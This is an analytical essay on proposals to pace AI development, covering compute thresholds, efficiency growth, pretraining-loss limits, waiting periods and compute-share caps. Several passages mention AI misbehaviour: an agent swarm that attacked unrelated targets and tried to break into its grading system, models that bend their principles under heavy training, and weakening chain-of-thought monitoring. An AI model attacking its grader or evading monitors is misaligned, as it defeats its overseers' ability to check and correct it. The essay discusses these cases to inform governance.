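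When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and in about 1.3 years if it grows sixfold each year. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ therefore makes up for only one or two years of progress, and lawmakers would soon have to lower it again.

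A lower threshold would also cover more developers. Heim and Pilz explain that rising efficiency lets companies with small budgets reach capabilities that only the largest companies had before, while the largest companies use the same improvements to move further ahead. They give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both hardware and methods improved. If lawmakers lower the threshold as efficiency rises, they can keep covering models as capable as those it first covered, but there will be many more of them. If they want to cover only the most capable models at any time, compute becomes a poor guide, because developers differ in efficiency. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, a competitor could exceed a threshold with a weaker model than one Anthropic trains below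 it.

Treaties that rely on counting chips have a related problem. The first post in *backslashN's Shortform* argues that governments may be unable to find every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. The reply is that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If training a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it would still take 10²⁶ after a threefold gain in efficiency. Both figures are guesses, but the margin could disappear quickly, since two more threefold gains would reduce the requirement to about 10²⁵.

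### Whether a compute limit also slows efficiency

So far the calculations have treated efficiency growth as independent of the limit, but a limit that covers research experiments might slow both.

Whitfill and colleagues formalize this idea with an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge. In the long run it gives

growth of efficiency = s × growth of experimental compute

where s is a constant that is smaller when new ideas become harder to find. They applied their model to OpenAI's own spending plans, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI agents would then complete month-long software tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing as before. That would be a large effect from slower compute growth, but it assumes that slower compute growth also slows the discovery of better methods.

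Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute it has taken to discover algorithmic improvements. He identified 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine of the improvements required negligible compute. Among the others, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year.

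This growth supports the idea that research depends on compute, but the amounts used were small. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight Nvidia H100 chips or more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. If the trend continues, a typical improvement will need about 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might have more effect.

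Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than they show. But researchers under a cap would probably waste less and look for improvements that take little compute to test.

Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who think limits on compute could slow efficiency gains substantially. Barnett estimates that the experiments that introduced the transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so even a strict cap would not have prevented its invention. But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so developers would have gained much less from it under such a cap. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers might overlook future inventions whose benefits appear only in large training runs.

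Whitfill and colleagues' equation leaves out researchers, but an appendix adds research labor, which can include work by AI, as a second input. The table uses illustrative numbers to show why this matters. Before the limit, all compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold. The limit then cuts the growth of all compute, including compute for experiments, to twofold a year.

| What efficiency depends on | Efficiency growth under the limit | Effective compute growth under the limit |
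|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor labor | 2.8× | 5.7× |
| Compute alone | 1.7× | 3.4× |
| Compute and labor equally, with labor doubling each year | 2× | 4× |
| Compute and labor equally, with AI increasing labor eightfold each year | 4× | 8× |

In the second and third rows, the limit slows effective compute more than a simple calculation would show, because it also slows efficiency growth. In the last row, efficiency grows faster than before the limit, but effective compute still grows more slowly than the 11-fold a year it would have reached with no limit and unchanged efficiency growth. METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes the last row more plausible than it was when Whitfill and colleagues published their model in 2025. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next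 year.

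## Pretraining loss and the pacing proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers and outside researchers proposed several ways to slow AI progress without estimating algorithmic efficiency. Some would limit a measure closer to what models can do, and others would slow the research that produces new models.

Doubts about compute as a basis for regulation had already appeared by 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that new laws on frontier AI largely assumed that more capable models would come from bigger pretraining runs. Meanwhile, the major companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason before it answers.

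In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested limiting pretraining loss instead. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. One pseudonymous commenter, Tenobrus, was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seemed to explain so much of the recent acceleration.

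### How a loss limit allows for efficiency

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

and its pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.92. At 50% it is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number.

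Pretraining loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses the same compute more efficiently. Suppose developers agree not to go below a loss that today's methods would reach with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If pretraining efficiency then triples, they reach that loss with 3 × 10²⁵, and if efficiency triples again, with 10²⁵. The compute allowed under the limit falls by eight-ninths, without anyone having to change the agreed loss or estimate efficiency. A nominal spending target adjusts for changes in velocity in the same way.

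Loss is also a more practical target than spending. Spending figures arrive late, but a developer can watch the loss fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit.

However, pretraining loss reflects only what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make the finished model far more capable without changing the base model's pretraining loss. A loss limit therefore accounts for changes in how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, but not for changes in how capable a model with that loss can become.

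### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki had given his reasons for wanting to slow down in a September essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's main safeguard was to monitor the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, for signs that the model was pursuing the wrong goals. This monitoring was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining was making models much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning.

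This observation gives him a reason to limit loss. When a model uses a skill through written reasoning, a monitor can read that reasoning, but it may have nothing to read if the model can use the skill without writing anything.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on November 22, disclosed OpenAI's loss figures, although they would show competitors where the company stood. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main values. The last column below converts them to probabilities, assuming they are natural logarithms per token.

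| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below a pretraining loss of 0.8. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet.

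He therefore proposed that developers agree on a limit, defined by loss and other measurements, and commit not to go beyond it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit.

Unlike a growth rule, such a limit has no timetable. Under a growth rule, the permitted level keeps rising even if safety research makes no progress. Pachocki's limit would stay fixed until researchers reached the milestone, whether that took a month or ten years. Pachocki does not say who would decide whether they had reached it.

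### The weaknesses he names

Pachocki lists four problems with his measure. One is that companies' figures are hard to compare, because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.92, which is about GPT-4's level. If the other splits it into 160 tokens, its loss per token is 0.75, below the 0.76 in the table. A per-token limit would stop the second company years before the first. Regulators can avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text for every company. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could set this up fairly easily (*Analysis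 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Loss is also hard to relate to the tests that developers act on. Unlike a score on a hacking test, a loss of 0.70 gives no idea of what a model could do to a company's network. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but half of it if the floor is 0.66. Equal steps in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, which makes it hard to choose how far apart successive limits should be.

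The last two problems affect when a limit should apply. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about them, because they think developers should slow down now anyway.

The researcher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of how the company measured it. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones. The company also acknowledged that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

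Pachocki's remaining problem, that loss misses improvements made outside pretraining, is the most serious for a limit, and Anthropic's reply concentrated on it.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, in part because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures he used to show that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

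| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason, and they scored far above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. The losses of Claude and OpenAI models cannot be compared directly because each company measures them with its own code, but the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

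If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a loss of 0.90, the limit would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and the 22-point rise in capability that came with them. It would have blocked only one model in the table, GPT-4.5, which was less capable than o3.

OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the company's loss curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Caputo had described this change. But pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and loss fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A loss limit would have slowed OpenAI very little in 2024 but would slow it much more now.

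The capability scores come from Anthropic's index, the AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models and uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's index.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could change their measured loss by organizing training differently or altering the format of the test, much as British banks kept lending outside the totals that the corset controlled. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than better pretraining.

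Pachocki's September essay supports both sides of this last point. He wrote that better pretraining weakens chain-of-thought monitoring, which is a reason to limit loss. But he warned that if developers train a well-behaved model hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its principles to reach them. A loss limit would encourage more of this training. Which danger is greater depends on whether monitors can still read the model's reasoning after heavy reinforcement learning, and Pachocki reports that they are already losing some of that ability.

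### The alternatives and the case for a limit anyway

Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers. In September Anthropic had already published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses.

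These measures are closer to the dangers people want to avoid, but some are harder to turn into a limit. For example, estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis. Kaplan objected to loss because developers would shift their effort to whatever it leaves out. That objection applies less to a measure of overall capability, but only if the benchmarks cover the abilities that matter.

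Other researchers still favor a loss limit. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that it could help companies develop safety standards, as they committed to do in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. Mowshowitz thinks it hardly matters at first whether companies' figures are comparable. He most wants to see how loss changes from one model to the next within each family.

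Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project analyzed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Such a system could probably build smarter successors despite the limit.

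They still support a loss limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think its gaps make it incomplete but not harmful, and that once companies have accepted one real limit, they can add others. A loss limit is also a concrete number, so it leaves less room for argument than a rule requiring a company to first make a convincing case that its model is safe.

Their main reservation is overhang, the progress that builds up unused under a limit. Researchers would continue to find better pretraining methods even if they could not use them to go below the agreed loss. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years a company would need only a ninth as much compute to reach the limit. If the limit then ended and the company trained a model with the original amount of compute, effective compute would jump ninefold in one step. Spies could also steal the unused methods and pass them to a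 competitor outside the agreement.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, which does more harm than good only if the later burst outweighs the time gained before it. Developers could soften the burst by raising the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well, so that less unused progress accumulates.

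### Capability growth at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but they don't show how fast it usually rises. Ivanov tried to measure that rate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them.

He took all the reasoning models with a public ECI score and an available base model, meaning the version that had only gone through pretraining. He left out one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it was too large for his computer. This gave him 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text from after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted the results for differences in tokens. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

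ECI score = a − b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly rise in the score when loss stays the same. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two finished models come from base models with equal loss, the one that appears a year later tends to score about 7 points higher. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

For comparison, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss.

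If the same held under a limit, capability would grow about half as fast as before. Over three years, the best score would rise by about 21 points instead of 40. The interval is consistent with progress slowing by anywhere from a quarter to about two-thirds. Ivanov thinks even a halving would be better than nothing and could turn out to be the right amount. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, halving it would return the company to about its pace of 2024 and 2025.

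Ivanov calculated loss on three datasets each of web pages, code and miscellaneous data, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This weakens Ord's objection that OpenAI had measured loss on code. The estimate changed more when Ivanov used models from only one company, though 52% remained within the margin of error.

Like velocity and algorithmic efficiency, c is a residual, so it could reflect longer reasoning or closer tuning to the benchmarks as well as better reinforcement learning. Newer models also tend to have lower loss, and with only 19 models it is difficult to separate the effects of date and loss.

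Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. Kaplan's figures suggest that such models can improve faster at a fixed loss. o3 came out about eleven months after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher. These scores are on Anthropic's index, so the comparison is rough. The gains also include the effect of introducing reasoning training, which Ivanov's estimate leaves out because every model in his sample already had it. His estimate would be too low if a similar advance arrived while a limit was in force.

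A limit would also change how developers behave, which is the Lucas critique applied to AI. Ivanov's data come from years when developers could improve both pretraining and later training. If a limit stopped them from improving pretraining, they would move researchers and compute to the later stages, and c would probably rise. This is why he says a limit could *at most* halve the speed of progress.

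But c could also fall. Reinforcement learning may produce smaller gains once developers have got most of what they can from a given base model, and Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent further progress depends on better pretraining. Some of the open-weight gains may also have come from imitating closed models with lower loss, and a limit on all developers would remove that source of gains.

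### Proposals that slow the research

Other proposals of late 2026 do not use loss. They differ in what they hold fixed and in the conditions they need to work.

| Proposal | What it holds fixed | What has to be true for it to slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Minimum time before a new model helps to build the next | Help from the newest models speeds up research |
| Cap on capabilities research | Largest share of a company's compute that can go to it | Better methods depend on experiments that need compute |
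| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth of capabilities | Regulators can measure that growth |

The waiting period comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, whose first essay on pacing, in September, gave two reasons to slow down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

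Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

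In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could then lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day version is an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Amodei said it could become longer.

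This rule needs no estimate of compute, efficiency or loss, and it tightens automatically if progress speeds up. Suppose a company takes 120 days between frontier models and relies heavily on each one to develop the next. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 12% longer. If AI has cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait makes it 47% longer. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

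Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, estimated the delays with the group's forecasting model. The two milestones are an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

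These are medians from wide distributions. Lifland assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A real rule would probably apply only to significantly better models, and someone would have to decide which models qualified.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by about six weeks. In Lifland's model, the effect was only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Research continued in the meantime, so the company could begin the run later with better methods.

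Even the longer waiting period would provide much less time than the year or two Amodei had hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the takeoff of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the danger very small will take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to begin negotiating that agreement.

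The AI Futures Project prefers to limit research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 no company devote more than 15% of its compute to capabilities research. Such research would include experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and internal use of AI for either purpose. Companies could use the rest of their compute to serve customers or study safety.

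To make this verifiable, a company would record every job that runs on its chips, convert different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. The sorting is the weak point, because Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, and a safety experiment may also make a model more capable. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to deceive the auditors.

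In their example, an unrestricted company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut this by more than three-quarters. But the cap applies to a share, so the permitted amount grows as the company buys more chips. If its total compute doubled every year, the compute used for capabilities research would return to its original amount in a little over two years. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, a single cut in experimental compute does not change the long-run growth of efficiency, so the cap would delay progress without permanently slowing it.

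Larsen and Dean estimate that it would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting. Their estimate depends on their forecasting assumptions, especially about how much researchers need compute for experiments. Barnett's finding that many pretraining improvements took little compute to discover gives some reason to expect a shorter delay.

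Companies could also move the compute back to capabilities research as soon as the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues accept that this would cause a burst of progress, like the one that could follow a loss limit.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, targets AI capabilities directly. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would let the government require limits on how fast they grow, and it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

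A limit of this kind would count every source of progress, including compute, pretraining methods and reinforcement learning. Regulators could, for example, allow eight index points a year instead of the 16.6 by which Epoch AI's frontier has been rising. But an index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. Ten points might mean somewhat better code at one level and the first useful scientific discoveries at another, but a growth limit would treat both as the same amount of progress. Developers could also dispute the score, since Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's already differ.

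Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At Epoch AI's rate, the best score would rise by another 25 points in that time.

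## What the monetary record implies for a limit on AI growth

Proposals for regulating AI that draw on finance have mostly borrowed from bank supervision, not monetary policy. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, in which independent experts would review AI models. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Hassabis likened it to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers.

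A more detailed comparison comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Under Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, regulators can make banks keep a larger cushion against losses when borrowing is unusually high relative to national income. Mehta would likewise make AI companies strengthen their safeguards when capabilities advance unusually fast. The main gauge of that speed would be growth, across the leading companies, in a score for each model:

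effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it matches the most autonomous system so far, and 1 for reach if it matches the most widely deployed.

Two of the problems with money targets would reappear here. First, someone has to estimate effective compute, which requires estimating algorithmic efficiency. Second, the autonomy scale restarts from the level of the most advanced systems, much as money targets did under base drift, so if every company's models became twice as autonomous, no autonomy score would change. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, and adds benchmark trends and tests for dangerous capabilities, which would catch some of what the score misses.

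One online sketch describes a central bank for AI that would let AI automate roughly half a percentage point of the world economy each year. But detailed comparisons between AI limits and money growth targets are hard to find, so most of what follows is inferred from two separate records.

### Where money and compute differ

The velocity of money drifted in both directions, falling for M1 in the 1980s and rising for M2 in the early 1990s. Algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, almost always rises, because developers who find a better method keep using it. A fixed cap on training compute therefore loosens every year, with no years of falling efficiency to offset the gains.

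As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed cap on compute would allow increasingly capable AI. Regulators know the direction of this error in advance, so they could write a declining compute allowance into the rule from the start. By contrast, a central bank in 1980 might have corrected for velocity in the wrong direction. The main exception for AI would be a deliberate switch to safer but less efficient methods, such as the AI Futures Project's scenario in which companies agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient because they carry less risk.

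Training efficiency also drifts much faster than velocity did. In the earlier example of a fixed M1 rule, the change in velocity left spending 28% below the plan after six and a half years. By any of the recent central estimates, the amount a unit of training compute can achieve at least doubles each year.

The trend can also break suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show two straight lines fitted to the figures OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. More compute also lowers loss, so these rates do not measure efficiency, and the second line covers less than a year. Still, M1 velocity had grown steadily for most of the postwar period before that trend changed, while OpenAI's earlier trend had lasted little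 more than three years. A limit set from that earlier trend in January 2026 would have been out of date within weeks.

Central banks could tell when a money target was misleading because they had monthly figures for inflation, which people cared about directly. When M1 rose far above its range in 1985, low inflation made M1 easier to ignore. AI regulators have no agreed index of capability to use in the same way. In August 2026, Fist and Khan of the think tank Institute for Progress noted that Anthropic's figures for its Mythos models suggested a new and faster trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up. Regulators would have tightened a compute limit that summer if they trusted Anthropic's figures, but not if they trusted Epoch AI's index.

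Even an agreed index would be less useful for AI policy than the inflation rate is for monetary policy. The inflation rate measures the harm a central bank wants to prevent, whereas a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of what a model might be able to do. The lack of a good outcome measure weakens any AI limit that relies on regular correction, especially a direct limit on capability.

Monetary mistakes were harmful, but central banks could reverse them. The Federal Reserve brought inflation down in the 1980s, though doing so caused about 14 point-years of unemployment. A government may have no such remedy for a dangerous AI capability, because nobody can take back a model once spies or criminals have copied it. Fist and Khan also point out that defenses against some uses of AI, such as engineering viruses, might not arrive in time to stop an attack. These risks are a reason to set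 a limit tighter than the central estimate of efficiency growth suggests, and to tighten it further before the evidence is conclusive.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some people will die under too tight a limit whom faster progress would have saved. Irreversibility therefore favors a tight limit only if the likely harm from moving too fast is much greater than the harm from moving too slowly. Many supporters of pacing believe that it is, but monetary history provides no evidence on that question.

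A central bank is also the only supplier of its country's currency and bank reserves, but no AI regulator supplies compute. In this respect a compute limit resembles the corset more than the Federal Reserve's targets. The corset restricted each British bank separately and drove borrowers to bank bills. The AI equivalent of those bills is work on chips that auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could use hidden chips to get around nearly every proposal for slowing AI. Even a waiting period would fail if a company could secretly run the restricted model.

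One evader also matters more in AI. A single bank that grew too fast in the 1970s usually had little effect on the national money supply, but a single developer that ignores a limit may build the most dangerous model in the world. The number of developers therefore weighs against AI limits, particularly those that cover only one country. The AI Futures Project partly answers this objection by arguing that a limit on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer advanced methods to steal.

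The limit's effect on the drift is more encouraging. When a central bank restricts money, interest rates rise and people find ways to hold less of it, so velocity rises and undoes part of the restriction. A compute limit that covered experiments could instead slow the drift. But it would also give developers a stronger incentive to look for methods that save compute, just as high interest rates gave American companies a reason to hold less cash.

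Nothing in the monetary record resembles AI's ability to speed up AI research. High interest rates encouraged banks to invent new accounts, but those accounts did not help banks invent more. A more capable AI model can help find the methods that produce an even more capable one, so efficiency growth might keep rising under a fixed cap. Fist and Khan cite a forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. They add that shortages of compute or diminishing returns to research could still hold progress to its current rate.

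If the acceleration continues, neither a fixed cap nor a rule that adjusts only for past efficiency growth will work. An early limit will also be more useful than a late one, because slower progress now means less help from AI with the next round of research.

### An efficiency-adjusted rule

A regulator could imitate McCallum's rule by subtracting recent efficiency growth from the growth in effective compute that it is willing to accept:

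compute allowance = target − average efficiency growth over the past two years

All quantities are in orders of magnitude per year. Suppose the target is 0.8, so effective compute may grow 6.3-fold a year. Efficiency has been growing by a steady 0.5, so regulators start with an allowance of 0.3 for training compute, which lets it double each year. Efficiency growth then rises to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 over the next four years. The table compares the adjusted rule with an allowance that stays at 0.3.

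| Year | Efficiency growth | Effective compute growth, fixed allowance | Adjusted allowance | Effective compute growth, adjusted allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.75 | 3.75 |

Four years of growth at the target rate would total 3.2 orders of magnitude. Under the fixed allowance the total is 4.2, so effective compute ends up ten times as high as planned. The adjusted rule overshoots by 0.55, or a factor of about 3.5. It does better than the fixed allowance but still underestimates efficiency growth every year, because it uses the average of the past two years, which is below the current rate while efficiency growth is rising.

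To hit the target in the fourth year alone, regulators would have to know that efficiency was growing by 0.9 and set an allowance of −0.1. That would require developers to cut training compute by about 21%, while the adjusted rule still lets them increase it by 12%.

If efficiency growth then stays at 0.9, the adjusted rule catches up in the sixth year, and the overshoot stops growing at 0.6, which is four times the planned level. Under the fixed allowance, the overshoot grows by another 0.4 every year. After any lasting change in efficiency growth, gradual or sudden, the two-year rule eventually leaves an overshoot of 1.5 times the change, here 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. With a four-year average like McCallum's, the overshoot would be 2.5 times the change, or 1.0.

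The adjusted rule works well when a change is temporary. Suppose efficiency grows by 0.9 for one year and then goes back to 0.5. Effective compute overshoots by 0.4 in that year and undershoots by 0.2 in each of the next two, which brings it back to the planned path.

Regulators who expected the acceleration to continue could assume that efficiency growth would change again by as much as it did last year. This would reduce the total overshoot in the table's example to 0.1. But after a one-year jump to 0.9, the same rule would require developers to cut training compute by two-thirds and then allow a fivefold increase a year later. Friedman feared that central banks would overcorrect in this way if they responded to current conditions, but a formula can cause the same problem.

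None of these rules deliberately makes up for past misses. When the adjusted rule sets the fifth year's allowance, it forgives the overshoot of 0.55 and starts from the actual level of effective compute. At the target rate of 0.8 a year, 0.55 is about eight months of growth, so models stay about eight months ahead of the plan. To return to the planned path by the end of the fifth year, with efficiency still growing by 0.9, regulators would need an allowance of

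0.8 − 0.9 − 0.55 = −0.65

Developers would have to cut training compute by 78%. They could still train better models than before, since effective compute would rise by 0.25, but they would need another use for most of their training chips. Spreading the correction over three years would require cuts of about 48% a year.

Forgiving the overshoot avoids cuts of that size, and regulators would probably face heavy pressure to do so. In monetary policy, forgiveness was sometimes also correct, when the demand for money had changed permanently. That reason does not apply to the overshoot in the example, which already allows for efficiency. Effective compute is 3.5 times as high as planned, and forgiving the overshoot means accepting the extra capability that comes with it.

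The example also assumes that regulators learn each year's efficiency growth exactly and as soon as the year ends. In practice they would have to choose between conflicting estimates. With a target of 0.8, a regulator who believed efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year would let training compute triple every year, while one who believed it grows sixfold would let compute grow by 5%. Averaging over more years helps with random errors, but not with a method that always underestimates efficiency growth. The overshoot would then keep growing even though the regulator was following the rule exactly.

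### Other designs and their costs

Regulators could avoid estimating efficiency by adjusting the limit whenever capabilities grew too fast. In one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a company must devote minimum shares of its compute, for example at least 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes. The government would measure capabilities with an index such as the ECI and change the minimums accordingly.

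This responds to every source of progress, including ones nobody has identified, but only after capabilities have grown and only if regulators trust the index. The minimums of 70% and 25% also leave companies just 5% of their compute for everything else, so regulators would have little room to tighten the rule further.

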